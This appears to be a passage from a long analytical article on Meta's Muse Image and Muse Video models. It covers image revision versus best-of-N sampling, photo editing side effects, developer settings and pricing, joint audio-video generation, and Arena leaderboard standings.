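*UniT*'s results are closer to Meta's, but the paper isn't independent of Meta, since most of its authors work at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Chen and colleagues trained BAGEL on about 12,000 examples of step-by-step revision, then let it generate up to ten pictures per request. On a test of how well pictures match their prompts, four successive revisions scored as well as the best of ten independent pictures. Best-of-N scores levelled off after a few pictures, as in Meta's experiment, while revision scores kept rising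 up to ten.

The two papers may differ on this because of the judge each used to select pictures. Chen and colleagues chose the best independent picture with HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people like, and then graded it on how well it followed the prompt. HPSv3 could therefore select an attractive picture with the wrong number of cups, which would then be graded poorly. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the judge and the final grader used much the same criteria.

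Best-of-N can keep improving up to a very large number of samples when the judge is even closer to the grader. In *SANA 1.5*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 2,048 pictures per prompt and raised their model's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96, with gains that they describe as log-linear. They had first tried commercial models as judges, but these gave inconsistent ratings and were strongly biased towards whichever picture came first. They then trained their own judge on about two million pictures labelled with GenEval's scoring software. The test prompts were new to this judge, but it had learned almost exactly what the benchmark rewards. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model, rose from 0.42 to 0.87 with the same method. No such scoring software exists for what people will like in a picture, so this result is probably a poor guide to how much best-of-N would help with an ordinary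 user's request.

On the same benchmark, revising pictures still scored higher than selecting the best one when both methods had the same limit on the number of pictures. In *Reflect-DiT*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller model from the SANA family, which scored 0.62 with one picture and 0.75 with the best of 20. A version that received written feedback, such as a note that the picture should contain five butterflies, reached 0.81 with at most 20 pictures. Some of that lead may come from the extra training this version needed. Li and colleagues also claimed to beat the larger SANA model's best-of-2,048 result, which they gave as 0.80, but that claim no longer holds because the current *SANA 1.5* paper gives the result as 0.96.

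These experiments also measure computation differently from Meta. The Carnegie Mellon group and the *UniT* team count pictures but not the text a model writes while criticising them, whereas Meta includes text. Chen and colleagues argue that drawing takes up most of the time, which is reasonable for a slow image generator but less so for a fast one. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) used generators that draw a picture in one step, and cut the combined time for drawing and judging by 63.3% solely by changing to a judge that needs less computation. If text were counted, as Meta does, revision would probably keep its lead in the other two experiments, but by a smaller margin.

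### How far the trend might continue

A log-linear trend may not continue beyond the range in which it was measured. Liu and colleagues followed four AI agents on 14 open-ended programming and research problems, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At first, several agents gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, so building on their earlier work was a better use of tokens than starting again. By the largest budgets, all four were still improving but gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so new attempts would have been a better use of tokens. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three separate attempts beat a single long attempt by 264 points.

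The image experiments offer weak evidence of the same pattern. When Qwen-Image generated 16 images, it did best with two separate sequences of eight, scoring 69.6%, against 69.2% for one sequence of 16. The difference is tiny, though a second benchmark showed the same order. Programming agents also get an exact score for every attempt, which Muse Image doesn't, so the comparison is only suggestive. If Muse Image follows the same pattern, its line will eventually bend, and with a lot of computation the best approach will be to revise several drafts separately and then choose among them. Meta compares deliberate reasoning with best-of-N but reports no test of the two together.

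## Editing photos, combining references and the developer version

Unintended changes matter more when Muse Image edits a photo than when it revises one of its own drafts, because the user knows what the photo looked like before. Someone who asks the model to remove a stranger from a holiday picture also wants the couple in front, the sea behind them and the light to stay the same. Meta promises edits that change "exactly what the user asks for".

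To remove the stranger, the model has to find the right person, generate the wall and water hidden behind him, and remove his shadow and reflection, which are in other parts of the picture. It should leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult for a model that produces a whole picture each time.

Many editing tools protect the rest of a photo with a mask, a second image that marks which pixels may change. After the edit, the software can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the marked area. The developer version of Muse Image doesn't accept a mask. According to Runware's *Editing images*, a reseller's guide to the model, users describe the target in words, and the model redraws the entire frame, including the parts they wanted to keep.

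Another reseller, fal, promises that everything outside the edit stays "pixel identical". This can't be literally true of large photos, because they come back smaller. Runware's account is also more believable because its own examples show the side effects.

In one of them, Runware asked the model to remove the "clutter" from a sideboard that held a vase, a framed print, some unopened mail and a phone charger. The model removed the vase and the print along with the mail. When Runware instead named the mail and the charger, said they were at the left end, and listed what should stay, the model kept the vase and the print. The error was only partly the model's, because the first instruction was ambiguous, but a mask would have prevented it.

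In the Meta AI app, ordinary users can circle, sketch or write on a picture to show what they want changed, which is close to using a mask. Developers can't mark up the image through Runware's version, so Runware advises them to identify an object by a distinguishing feature and its position, and to describe what continues behind it, such as the direction of the floorboards. It also advises against describing the whole scene again, since a long description of a living room "and no moving box on the rug" is likely to produce a new living room rather than an edit of the original.

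### Several edits in a row

In one of Meta's examples, a user asks for a living room in Japandi style, a mixture of Japanese and Scandinavian design. The user then asks to bring back the lamp and cabinet from the first image, and finally asks for a before-and-after picture.

The second request is the hardest. The restyled room no longer contains the old lamp and cabinet, so a model using only its latest picture would have to make them up. Muse Image has to return to the first image, pick out the two objects, fit them to the light and perspective of the new room, and leave everything else unchanged. The last request requires both versions of the room, and any further change to either would spoil the comparison.

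In the Meta AI app, the assistant keeps the whole conversation available, so users can refer back to an earlier picture. Developers make a series of edits by sending each result back with a new instruction. To restore the lamp, a developer would presumably have to send the original photo too.

Each new edit can also spoil parts of the photo that were already right. Suppose a photo has 20 details that the user cares about, and each has a 99% chance of surviving one edit. All 20 would survive one edit about 82% of the time, three edits in a row 55%, and ten edits 13%. Nobody has published the real rates for Muse Image, and they surely differ between a patch of sky and a face.

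Runware demonstrates the problem on a photo of a road bike, removing a wheelie bin, a parked car and a garden hose in three successive edits. The bike kept its shape and position, but the brick wall behind it changed slightly. That change would matter to an estate agent selling the house, though hardly to someone selling the bike.

Runware therefore recommends putting independent changes into one instruction. Users can also limit the damage by going back to the original photo for each edit and repeating all the instructions so far, so that the final picture has been redrawn only once. But Muse Image gives a slightly different result each time. Many image generators accept a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point so that users can reproduce a picture, but Runware's version of Muse Image doesn't. A developer who starts again may lose a result that the client had already approved.

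### Combining several pictures

Muse Image can also combine elements from several reference images, such as a person from one, a jacket from another and a room from a third. Users can place these images among the words of the prompt. One of Meta's examples, again of a living room, includes nine images in this way.

Placing each image next to the words that refer to it helps the model determine what to take from it. If one photo shows a green armchair on a striped rug, the user might want the chair, the rug, or only the shade of green. The photos will also have different lighting and camera angles, so the model may have to turn the armchair and generate a side that the photo doesn't show.

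Developers who use Runware send the images as a list, separate from the text, so they have to explain in the prompt what each one is for. Runware and other resellers accept up to ten images, though the trial page in Vercel's *Muse Image 1.0* takes only four.

Small details are a particular problem in these compositions. A finished picture has about 2.5 million pixels, so a lamp that fills 2% of it covers about 50,000, roughly a 220-by-220 square. A fine pattern on the lampshade may not survive at that size, even if the model processed the reference perfectly.

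### How well it did in outside tests

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, runs the same prompts on all of them. OpenRouter's *Meta: Muse Image* lists five tests that involve reference images, with these results as of November 2026:

| Task | What had to stay the same | Place among 62 models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one cup from a row of five | The other cups and their surroundings | Joint 1st |
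| Remove a person, with shadow and reflection | Two other people, with theirs | Joint 1st |
| Show a mug on a café table | The mug's shape, colours and painted details | Joint 1st |
| Change the text on a sign | The sign, wall, lighting and framing | Joint 5th |
| Combine a person, a room, a jacket and a mug | All four | Joint 18th |

Muse Image did best when it had one photo and one clearly described change. Its removal of a person was especially good, since it had to remove one reflection in a shop window and leave two others. It did worst at combining four references, which is some evidence that keeping several objects intact together is harder for it than keeping one intact.

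The sign result is slightly odd because Muse Image tied for first place when OpenRouter asked for a new poster with a long, exact line of text, so it can evidently render text correctly. It may have changed something else in the photo, or a few other models may have done the job better.

However, each row is a single prompt, and a tie for first place could include one other model or dozens. OpenRouter earns money from Muse Image but also sells access to competing models, so it has little reason to favour Muse Image.

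Restoring old photos is riskier than these tests suggest. In Runware's example, the model restores the colours and wood grain in a faded family picture and keeps the people's poses. But Runware warns that the model redraws faces, and advises developers to check that each person is still recognisable. Meta offers ordinary users the same kind of repair as a one-tap preset. A user restoring a photo of a great-grandmother may have no other picture of her, and might not notice that her face has changed.

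### Limits and switches for developers

On 9 July, Meta opened the Meta Model API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models, with a version of Muse Spark. OpenRouter and Vercel both date the release of Muse Image to 26 August 2026, about seven weeks after the public launch.

Runware lists eight output sizes for the model, from a square of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels to a wide strip of 2,352 by 1,008. All contain about 2.5 million pixels, so developers can choose the picture's shape but can't ask for a larger one. For an edit, they can instead match the output to the proportions of the photo they send. Other resellers offer a ninth shape, a tall strip.

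The software shrinks any reference image that is larger than the output. A 6,000 by 4,000 pixel photo, a common size for a professional camera, goes from 24 million pixels to about a tenth of that. Lettering 30 pixels high on a product label shrinks to about 10 pixels, and the model may have to infer some of it. The edited photo is also returned at the smaller size, which is fine for Instagram but a drawback for large prints.

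Developers can adjust five settings that affect how the model works or what it will draw:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | On | Looks up current facts |
| Image search | On | Finds pictures of real places, products, logos and styles |
| Shell | On | Runs code to lay out charts, tables and similar structures |
| Thinking level | High | Sets how much the model reasons before it draws |
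| Moderation | Auto | Limits some age-inappropriate content; "low" filters less |

The first three cost nothing extra, though a simple edit such as removing a box from a rug doesn't require looking anything up. Runware suggests leaving the thinking level on high for edits because the model plans the change before drawing it. Developers can't turn moderation off entirely, but they can switch Runware's own additional content check on or off.

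Most of these details come from resellers. On 24 August, two days before the release, the *Models* page of Meta's developer documentation still listed only versions of Muse Spark. But Meta confirms in its launch post that Muse Image can search the web and run code, and Oxen's *muse-image-1-0* also lists "high" as the default thinking level. The other defaults could be Runware's rather than Meta's.

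On its developer site, Meta also advertises "anchored composition for consistent edits". This presumably means that chosen parts of a picture stay fixed while others change.

### What 10,000 pictures cost

Meta charges developers $0.01 an image, and the resellers OpenRouter, Vercel and Krea list the same price. An advertiser who wants 10,000 variants of a picture, with different backgrounds or slogans for different audiences, would pay $100.

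The table compares this with May 2026 prices from two rivals, Luma and OpenAI. Luma's prices come from The Decoder's *Luma opens Uni-1.1 image model API*. OpenAI's come from its *gpt-image-1-mini*, which covers one of its older and smaller models.

| Model | Price per image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Image | $0.01 | $100 |
| OpenAI gpt-image-1-mini, high quality, square | $0.036 | $360 |
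| OpenAI gpt-image-1-mini, high quality, wide | $0.052 | $520 |
| Luma Uni-1.1 | from $0.0404 | from $404 |
| Luma Uni-1.1, higher-quality tier | $0.10 | $1,000 |

Luma also charges $0.003 for each reference image, so including one product photo with every request would add $30. The price difference between OpenAI and Muse Image is larger per pixel, because the square OpenAI picture has only about a million pixels. By that measure, OpenAI costs more than eight times as much.

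The rivals' prices are for older models, and OpenAI in particular has released much better ones since. Still, Meta entered the market well below what others were charging a few months earlier. Cheap image models often lack the abilities discussed here. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* says the company's cheapest image model, Nano Banana 2 Lite, is not optimised for several references or for a series of edits. Meta's model offers both for a cent. It is unclear whether that covers Meta's costs, since the model may also search, run code and revise its draft before it returns the picture.

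The $100 is probably the smallest part of a real campaign's bill. If the advertiser generates three versions of each picture and keeps the best, the cost rises to $300. Someone then has to check the results for altered logos and deformed products. At ten seconds a picture, checking 10,000 takes about 28 hours, and an employee's wages for that time would easily exceed what Meta charges. Generating the pictures one after another would take about 52 hours at OpenRouter's typical 19 seconds each, but a developer can send many requests at once.

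### Stories, rooms and advertisements

Users of Meta's own apps see almost none of this. Instagram Stories has ready-made effects that people apply with a tap. Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* mentions one that imitates a disposable camera and another called "Puffer". Users can preview an effect before applying it, or type their own request. Meta told Engadget that the free allowance varies with the service and the user's location. People who use it up can wait for it to reset or subscribe to Meta One, its paid plan.

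Meta also invites users to photograph a room and have it redesigned with real products from the web or Facebook Marketplace. This depends on both abilities discussed above, since the model has to leave the walls and windows unchanged while making an added sofa look like the one on sale. A single photo doesn't give the model reliable measurements, so the sofa may be too big for the room even if it fits in the picture.

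According to Social Media Today's *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers*, Meta AI's room feature can also furnish a shopper's room with products from businesses' catalogues and link to the shop. Meta also wants advertisers to use Muse Image to restyle existing advertisements and make still pictures from video. According to Meta, early testers found the pictures more photorealistic and the products better preserved. More than 8 million advertisers already use at least one of Meta's generative AI tools.

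As of July 2026, Meta had not said whether advertisers would have to opt in to Muse Image or would get it automatically. Advertisers have good reason to care about the default. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that Meta enrolled the outdoor retailer REI in an earlier AI tool, not Muse Image, without REI's knowledge. In June 2026, the tool deformed a bicycle in one of REI's Instagram advertisements, which ran for about a week before the marketing team noticed.

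By December 2026, Meta had launched the Stories effects, the room redesigns and the developer version. It is less clear whether the version promised for Advantage+ creative had launched. Social Media Today wrote as though it had, while PPC Land reported in July that advertisers did not yet have access. Advertisers may not have to wait for it, because other companies can build on the developer version. AdGreetz, an advertising technology firm, has added Muse Image to its software for making ad variants and catalogue pictures.

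## Muse Video and its native audio

Meta's July preview of Muse Video consists of one paragraph, nine sample clips and a ranking chart. The model turns a written description into a short video with speech, sound effects and music. Meta advertises "native audio", which normally means the video model produces the sound itself. Meta also claims "competitive performance" in visual quality, consistency over time and following prompts, and cites third place on Arena, the public voting site.

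Meta published the prompt for each clip, though it shortened three of the prompts. The model hasn't been publicly released for testing, so the prompts are the best guide to what Meta wanted it to do. The clips are weak evidence of how reliably the model follows them, because Meta doesn't report how many attempts each clip took.

### Five ducklings from start to finish

In one clip, a mother duck leads five ducklings towards a kerb. The smallest struggles to climb it, then hops up and rejoins the others. Meta's prompt specifies "exactly five" ducklings and forbids adding, removing or duplicating any. This tests temporal consistency, which means that things stay the same from one moment to the next unless something in the scene changes them.

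A ten-second video at 24 frames a second contains 240 still pictures. If a model drew each one independently, the ducklings would keep changing size, colour and number. Video models therefore work on many frames together. Most use attention, which compares each small patch of one frame with patches in other frames, so a duckling's wing in frame 80 can match the same wing in frame 40.

Attention helps each duckling look the same over time, but the network has no explicit count of the five ducklings, so the number on screen depends on whether it keeps matching the right patches. This is difficult because ducklings look nearly identical and walk close together. When one passes in front of another, the two briefly form a single yellow shape, and the network can easily produce one or three birds afterward instead of two.

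The prompt requires all five to stay visible throughout, so it doesn't test the hardest case. A duckling that walked behind its mother for two seconds would be harder to track, because it would be missing from 48 frames and there would be nothing to match it against.

### A podcast host with set lines

In another clip, a podcast host complains into a studio microphone that the alphabet is in the wrong order. Meta wrote the host's 37 words, so viewers can check whether the model delivers every one. They can also check whether the lips match the sound. A speaker's lips close for the b in "alphabet" and the p in "accepted", so if the mouth is open during either sound, the voice seems to belong to someone else.

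Broadcasting engineers estimate that viewers notice when sound arrives about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. At 24 frames a second, each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds, so the voice can run ahead of the lips by roughly one frame before viewers notice.

Small timing errors can also build up. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, the host's lines take about 15 seconds. If the lips moved 2% more slowly than the voice, they would be 0.3 seconds behind by the last word.

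Six of the nine published prompts specify sound, and they differ a lot in how easily a viewer could catch a timing error:

| Clip | Sound in the prompt | Where an error would show |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast host | Set lines, spoken on camera | Lips |
| Kettle advertisement | A spoken line, pouring, steam, soft music | Lips, and the start of the pour |
| Juggler who drops his oranges | Quiet room, crisp sound effects | Catches and impacts |
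| Lemonade commercial | Pouring, clinking glass, music, voice-over | The pour and the clinks |
| Paper cut-out lesson on Bernoulli's principle | Narrator, rustling paper, music | Only if the narration and pictures get out of step |
| Night walk by a frozen pond | Water, breeze, footsteps | Perhaps the footsteps |

Only the first two call for someone speaking on camera. The breeze by the pond could be a full second late without anyone noticing.

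### Why sound and picture drift apart

Video models usually compress pictures and sound before processing them, and the two compressed versions have different numbers of steps per second. Some encoders merge every eight frames into one step, which leaves three video steps per second at 24 frames a second. The audio encoder might produce 25 steps per second, so each video step corresponds to about eight audio steps. The network has to learn this correspondence and work out where within a video step the lips close. Viewers can notice sound that comes a tenth of a second early, which is less than a third of one video step.

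The compressed versions of the audio and video may also be unrelated. *OmniVAE* (2026) points out that joint systems generally use separately trained audio and video encoders. A handclap then has one code as a picture and an unrelated code as a sound, and the generator has to learn from examples that they belong together, unless engineers supply extra information about the match. *OmniVAE* instead trains the encoders so that the codes for matching sounds and pictures are aligned before they reach the generator.

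### Movie Gen added the sound afterwards

Meta's earlier video project, Movie Gen, presented in October 2024 as a set of four systems, used a separate model for sound. According to *Familiar Faces, Synthetic Soundtracks*, the video model could produce up to 256 frames at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or 16 seconds at 16 frames a second. TechRadar's *You'll want to try Meta's amazing new AI video generator* noted that this frame rate is below any filming standard, and that a clip would last only about ten seconds at the more usual 24 frames a second.

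The separate audio model had 13 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *Meta is entering the AI video wars with powerful Movie Gen* reported that Meta trained it on more than a million hours of audio, then fine-tuned it on selected recordings with text descriptions. The model produced background noise, sound effects timed to the action, and music to suit the mood, but the article doesn't mention speech.

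In this kind of system, the video model finishes a silent clip and the audio model then generates a soundtrack to fit it. If water starts pouring from the kettle at frame 60, the sound of pouring should start at 2.5 seconds. Because the models are separate, engineers can improve either one without retraining the other, and the audio model can in principle add sound to any video, including camera footage.

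But the picture is already final when the audio model starts. The video model would have to move the podcast host's lips through 37 words without a voice to follow. If the mouth stopped two seconds too soon, the audio model could only rush the lines or let the voice continue over closed lips. Generating the voice first and fitting the face to it would solve this problem, but it would create a similar one for the juggler, because the sound of the oranges landing would be fixed before the video model had generated the oranges.

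### Generating both together

With joint generation, neither the picture nor the sound has to be made first. A joint diffusion model starts with both as noise and removes a little from each at every step, and it can use the rough version of each to help clean up the other. If the rough sound already has a pause after the host's first sentence, the network can close the mouth there. If the rough picture has an orange landing early, the network can move the thud to match. It can therefore settle much of the timing while both are still easy to change.

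Researchers have tried two main ways of generating video and audio together. The most common design among recent open models uses two networks, one for video and one for audio, which exchange information through attention in both directions. *OmniVAE* traces this design to MM-Diffusion, a 2023 system, and lists Ovi, LTX-2 and *MOVA* (2026) as current examples. In at least one such model, the two networks differ in size.

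*ProAV-DiT* (2025) describes the alternative, a single network for both video and audio. Its encoder compresses the video into three flat grids and the audio into another three, and the system stacks all six like frames of a short video. An unmodified video network can then process them, using the same attention mechanism for both.

Generating audio and video together doesn't guarantee good timing. Early on, both are mostly noise, so neither is much use as a guide for the other. This may be why a model called Harmony was also trained on easier tasks, in which it generated video to match existing audio or audio to match existing video. When one of the two is already finished, the network can learn much more easily which sounds and images belong together.

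Length is another limitation. According to *Encore* (2026), existing joint methods produced either short, well-synchronised clips or longer ones at low resolution and without speech. *Encore* presents its own system for clips of any length, so its team had some interest in emphasising the gap, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic above, since small differences in speed matter more in a longer clip.

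If the mother duck crossed the screen from left to right, her quacking should move from the left speaker to the right one. *Hear the World in Stereo* (2026) describes matching a sound's apparent position to on-screen movement as largely unexplored, even in models with good timing.

Meta has not said whether Muse Video uses a single network or two linked ones, and "native audio" could describe either. Muse Video shares its pretraining base with Muse Image, but this doesn't show which design it uses, because Muse Image makes no sound. Either the base already included audio that Muse Image doesn't use, or Meta added the ability later when it trained Muse Video.

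*MuseVideoAI*, a hunted.space listing by the maker of an unofficial site, describes Muse Video as the first mainstream model to produce picture and sound "in a single pass". Meta's post contains neither the "first" claim nor the "single pass" claim, and Muse Video was not the first. OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 all generate sound natively, and Meta's ranking chart compares Muse Video with models from these companies.

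### The weaknesses Meta admits

Meta lists "audio-video synchronization and physically accurate fast motion" as "current performance gaps" but gives no measurements for either, so the gaps could be small or large. The admission about synchronization is still significant because Meta promotes the model for its native audio. It also suggests that Meta's design, whatever it is, hasn't solved the timing problem by itself.

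The juggling clip shows why fast motion is hard. An orange thrown half a metre into the air leaves the hand at about 3.1 metres a second. At 24 frames a second, it travels 13 centimetres before the next frame, which is more than its own width. Its positions in the two frames therefore don't overlap, and the network has to match several identical oranges from one frame to the next. If it matches them wrongly, two may merge or one may vanish in mid-air.

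Compression makes this worse. The orange takes about 0.32 seconds to reach the top of its flight. If an encoder merged eight frames into one step, that step would cover the entire rise, and the decoder would have to reconstruct the path from a very compact description. Real footage of fast objects is also often blurred, so training videos give a model less information about how such objects look in flight.

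Movement in a generated video can be wrong even when every frame looks right. An orange dropped from one metre should reach the floor in 0.45 seconds, or about 11 frames. If it took 16 frames, each frame might look normal, but the orange would fall as if gravity were less than half as strong. Video models can produce this kind of floating movement because they generally learn how things move from examples, without an equation for gravity.

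Meta's prompt for the juggler calls for "gentle slow-motion", which makes the task much easier. At a quarter of normal speed, the orange moves only about 3 centimetres between frames, so its positions in consecutive frames overlap. Viewers also can't tell whether it falls too slowly, because they don't know how much the video has been slowed down. They could still notice if it fell at a constant speed, since a falling object should accelerate at any playback rate.

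The prompts for the kettle and lemonade advertisements also include slow motion, which is common in advertising, and Meta may have chosen it for its looks. Still, a third of the published prompts specify slow motion, and the panda tumbling down a slope is perhaps the only clip that has to show fast, natural movement.

The two weaknesses also compound each other. Fast events often make short, sharp sounds, such as a catch or a clink, which viewers can compare with an exact moment in the picture. If an orange lands three frames late, its thud will be out of sync unless the model delays the sound by the same amount.

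### Whether anyone can use it

Meta apparently had not released Muse Video by early December 2026, five months after promising to make it available to creators and in Meta AI. No later release announcement is known.

The models Meta offers developers also suggest that Muse Video was not widely available. On 22 September, Meta included Muse Image on its developer site, along with language models and a transcription model, but not Muse Video. In November, three Muse models reached Google Cloud, and Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud* describes all three as models for coding and other multi-step or repetitive tasks. Meta may still have given a few selected creators access, since a small trial would not necessarily appear in either list.

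Meta also hasn't published a price, a resolution or a maximum clip length. Two of the prompts specify a "~10-second" moment, one calls for widescreen video and another for a phone's vertical format. According to a Meta help page, ten seconds was also the limit for editing videos in Meta AI and Vibes in April 2026, but that page is older than Muse Video. The podcast host would have to speak at about 220 words a minute to fit the lines into ten seconds. That is possible but fast, so the clip may well be longer.

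A long wait would have a precedent in Movie Gen, which Meta first limited to selected filmmakers and planned to bring to Instagram in 2025. But when Vibes opened that September, it still relied on other companies' technology.

Several other products are easy to mistake for a release:

- Muse Realtime Avatar animates the character that users see when they video chat with Meta's assistant. Perez, in *Meta says US users can now video chat with their Muse AI*, reported in November that the feature was open to everyone in the United States. The avatar responds during a live conversation, whereas Muse Video makes a clip from a written description.
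- The dancing characters in Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* also belong to the assistant.
- The unofficial MuseVideoAI site invites visitors to make clips with "Meta's Muse Video" for free. Its listing doesn't explain how it could offer a model that Meta hadn't released, and anything made there is poor evidence of what Muse Video can do.

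## How the models ranked in public votes

Meta has not released Muse Video, but people have been judging its clips on the voting site Arena. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), both Muse models joined the site's rankings on 7 July, the day Meta announced them. Muse Image started second for making pictures from text and had fallen to thirteenth by mid-November, although its rating had hardly changed.

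### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, gets two results and votes for one without knowing which models made them. Arena calculates ratings from all the votes. *Music Arena* (2025), which applies the same idea to music, explains that such sites order models by Bradley–Terry coefficients or by related scores such as Elo. A Bradley–Terry fit finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. As in Elo, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other, but the fit uses all the votes at once, whereas a chess player's Elo rating changes after every game.

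This lets Arena compare models that voters have rarely or never seen side by side. Suppose model A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C. Each result implies a gap of 100 points, so A should be 200 points above C and get about 76% of the votes against it. The prediction can fail if people want different things from different pictures. If A is good at portraits and C is good at lettering, a single score for each can't describe how they compare.

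Every rating has a 95% confidence interval, whose width depends mostly on the number of votes. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, the interval extends above and below the rating by roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Muse Video had 2,178 votes in early September, which gives 15 points, and Arena listed it at 1,456 ± 15.

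Arena handles near-ties with a "rank spread", the range of places a model could hold given the intervals around the scores. In mid-November, Muse Image scored 1,266 ± 4, just below Reve 2.0, from the start-up Reve, at 1,268 ± 6. Their intervals overlapped, so both had a rank spread of 12 to 13. No lower-ranked model had an interval that reached 1,262, the bottom of Muse Image's, so thirteenth was the lowest place Muse Image could plausibly hold.

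### The standings at launch

Meta took its launch rankings from Arena on 5 July. Muse Image ranked second to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 in text-to-image, single-image editing and multi-image editing. Muse Video ranked third in text-to-video, behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

Noqta's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Debuts Muse Image and Muse Video AI Models* (2026) gives Muse Image's text-to-image rating at launch as 1,280. Noqta is a weak source, but the number is plausible because Arena listed the model at 1,269 in late October.

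The third-placed models are less certain. On 5 June, a month before the launch, Reve 2.0 was second in text-to-image with a score of 1,273, and a Google model was third with 1,269. Carat's *Meta's first image AI 'Muse' just beat Google* (2026), a blog post by a company that resells image models, puts Google's Nano Banana 2 fourth in July, so Reve 2.0 was probably third. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 was probably third in single-image editing. It had been second before Muse Image arrived, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*.

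The win rates in the table are based on Arena's ratings from mid-November for images and early September for video. These are a better basis than the July ratings of the same models because they include more votes.

| Muse model and task | Opponent | Muse's lead in points | Expected share of votes for Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Image, text-to-image | GPT Image 2 | −116 | 34% |
| Muse Image, text-to-image | Reve 2.0 | −2 | 50% |
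| Muse Image, single-image editing | GPT Image 2 | −62 | 41% |
| Muse Image, single-image editing | MAI-Image-2.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Muse Video, text-to-video | Gemini Omni Flash | −55 | 42% |
| Muse Video, text-to-video | Seedance 2.0 | −23 | 47% |

In text-to-image votes, people prefer GPT Image 2 about twice as often as Muse Image, which is practically equal with Reve 2.0 at the front of the group behind OpenAI. OpenAI's lead was just as large before Meta entered. On 5 June, GPT Image 2 was 112 points ahead of Reve 2.0. The competition was closer in image editing. On 22 May, five models had ratings between 1,387 and 1,392, and Muse Image's later rating of 1,400 is only slightly above them.

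The July rankings also depended on early votes. Meta's figures date from two days before Arena listed the models publicly, so the votes must have come from testing before release. Arena revised GPT Image 2's score in May to reflect its "full user base", which suggests that an early score can come from a narrower group of voters. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported Seedance 2.0 at 1,460 while Arena still labelled the result preliminary. By September the model's score had risen 19 points to 1,479, a change nearly as large as the gap between Seedance 2.0 and Muse Video.

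### The standings in the autumn

Muse Image probably lost second place in text-to-image within days. On 9 July, Arena added Reve 2.1, which had a rating of about 1,300 in the autumn. On 10 August, Microsoft announced that its new model, MAI-Image-2.6, had taken second place (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 8 September with the two developer versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Flare, and Sunburst took first place.

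Muse Image ranked ninth on Arena at the end of October. Two weeks later it was twelfth, because OpenAI had added two more models and Reve 2.0 had moved two points ahead of it. It then dropped to thirteenth when Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 arrived. Its rating fell by only three points over those weeks. Of the 11 models that have passed it since July, ten are newer, and the other is Reve 2.0, with which it is tied.

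These are the most recent standings for each task:

| Task | Date | Muse's place | Muse's rating | Leader's rating | Expected share against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | Mid-November | 13th | 1,266 | 1,428 | 28% |
| Single-image editing | 16 November | 13th | 1,400 | 1,519 | 34% |
| Text-to-video | Early September | 9th | 1,456 | 1,515 | 42% |

GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst leads both image tasks, and a Google model leads in video. Muse Image ranks thirteenth in text-to-image, but five of the twelve models above it come from OpenAI. Counting only each company's best model, Meta ranks sixth, after OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, SpaceXAI and Reve.

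Muse Video fell six places in two months, apparently because models that Arena added after July ranked above it. Its rank spread was 6 to 9, so its exact place is uncertain. Arena's log lists no further additions to the text-to-video ranking between early September and 26 October, so a large change over those weeks is unlikely.

Arena (2026) lists Meta's image model as "Muse Image", with no version number or setting, and its log up to 26 October has no second entry for the model. Several OpenAI models have a label such as "Medium", which roughly indicates how much effort the model was allowed. The listing doesn't show which thinking level Arena uses for Muse Image.

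Muse Image still does well on price. Arena plots each model's rating against its median cost per image, and in editing, no model that costs as little as Muse Image, about one cent, has a higher rating. The cheapest model with a higher rating is GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, at about three cents. Based on their ratings, people should prefer Muse Image's edit to Flare's about 41% of the time. Arena lacked cost data for 18 of the 64 models, so one of those could be better value. In Arena's art category, where Muse Image was rated 1,253 on 29 November, it also has no higher-rated competitor at its price or below.

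### A second set of votes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own public vote. Unlike Arena, it supplies the prompts, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, which described the site when it opened in 2024. Muse Image ranked seventh on the company's *Text to Image Leaderboard* in late September, with 1,112 points. The scale differs from Arena's because Artificial Analysis fixes one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000.

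Muse Image does better on Artificial Analysis than on Arena. For pictures made from text, its expected share of votes against GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst is 38% on Artificial Analysis and 28% on Arena. In Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, it was sixth with a score of 1,117, five points behind GPT Image 2, so the two are practically equal. On Arena, GPT Image 2 is 62 points ahead in editing.

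The prompts and the voters are more likely to explain this than the settings. Artificial Analysis tests GPT Image 2 at high effort and Arena lists it at medium, which should if anything favour OpenAI on Artificial Analysis. Visitors comparing two answers to a stranger's prompt may care less about details and vote more randomly than people who wrote the prompt themselves and know exactly what they wanted. Random votes pull all the ratings closer together.

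### What voters can and can't see

*Music Arena* makes a reasonable case for live voting. The same pool of voters judges all the models by the same procedure, which is rarely true of tests that companies arrange for themselves. People vote while using the models for their own purposes, so their requests are fairly realistic. Arena had also collected more than 32 million votes for image editing by mid-November.

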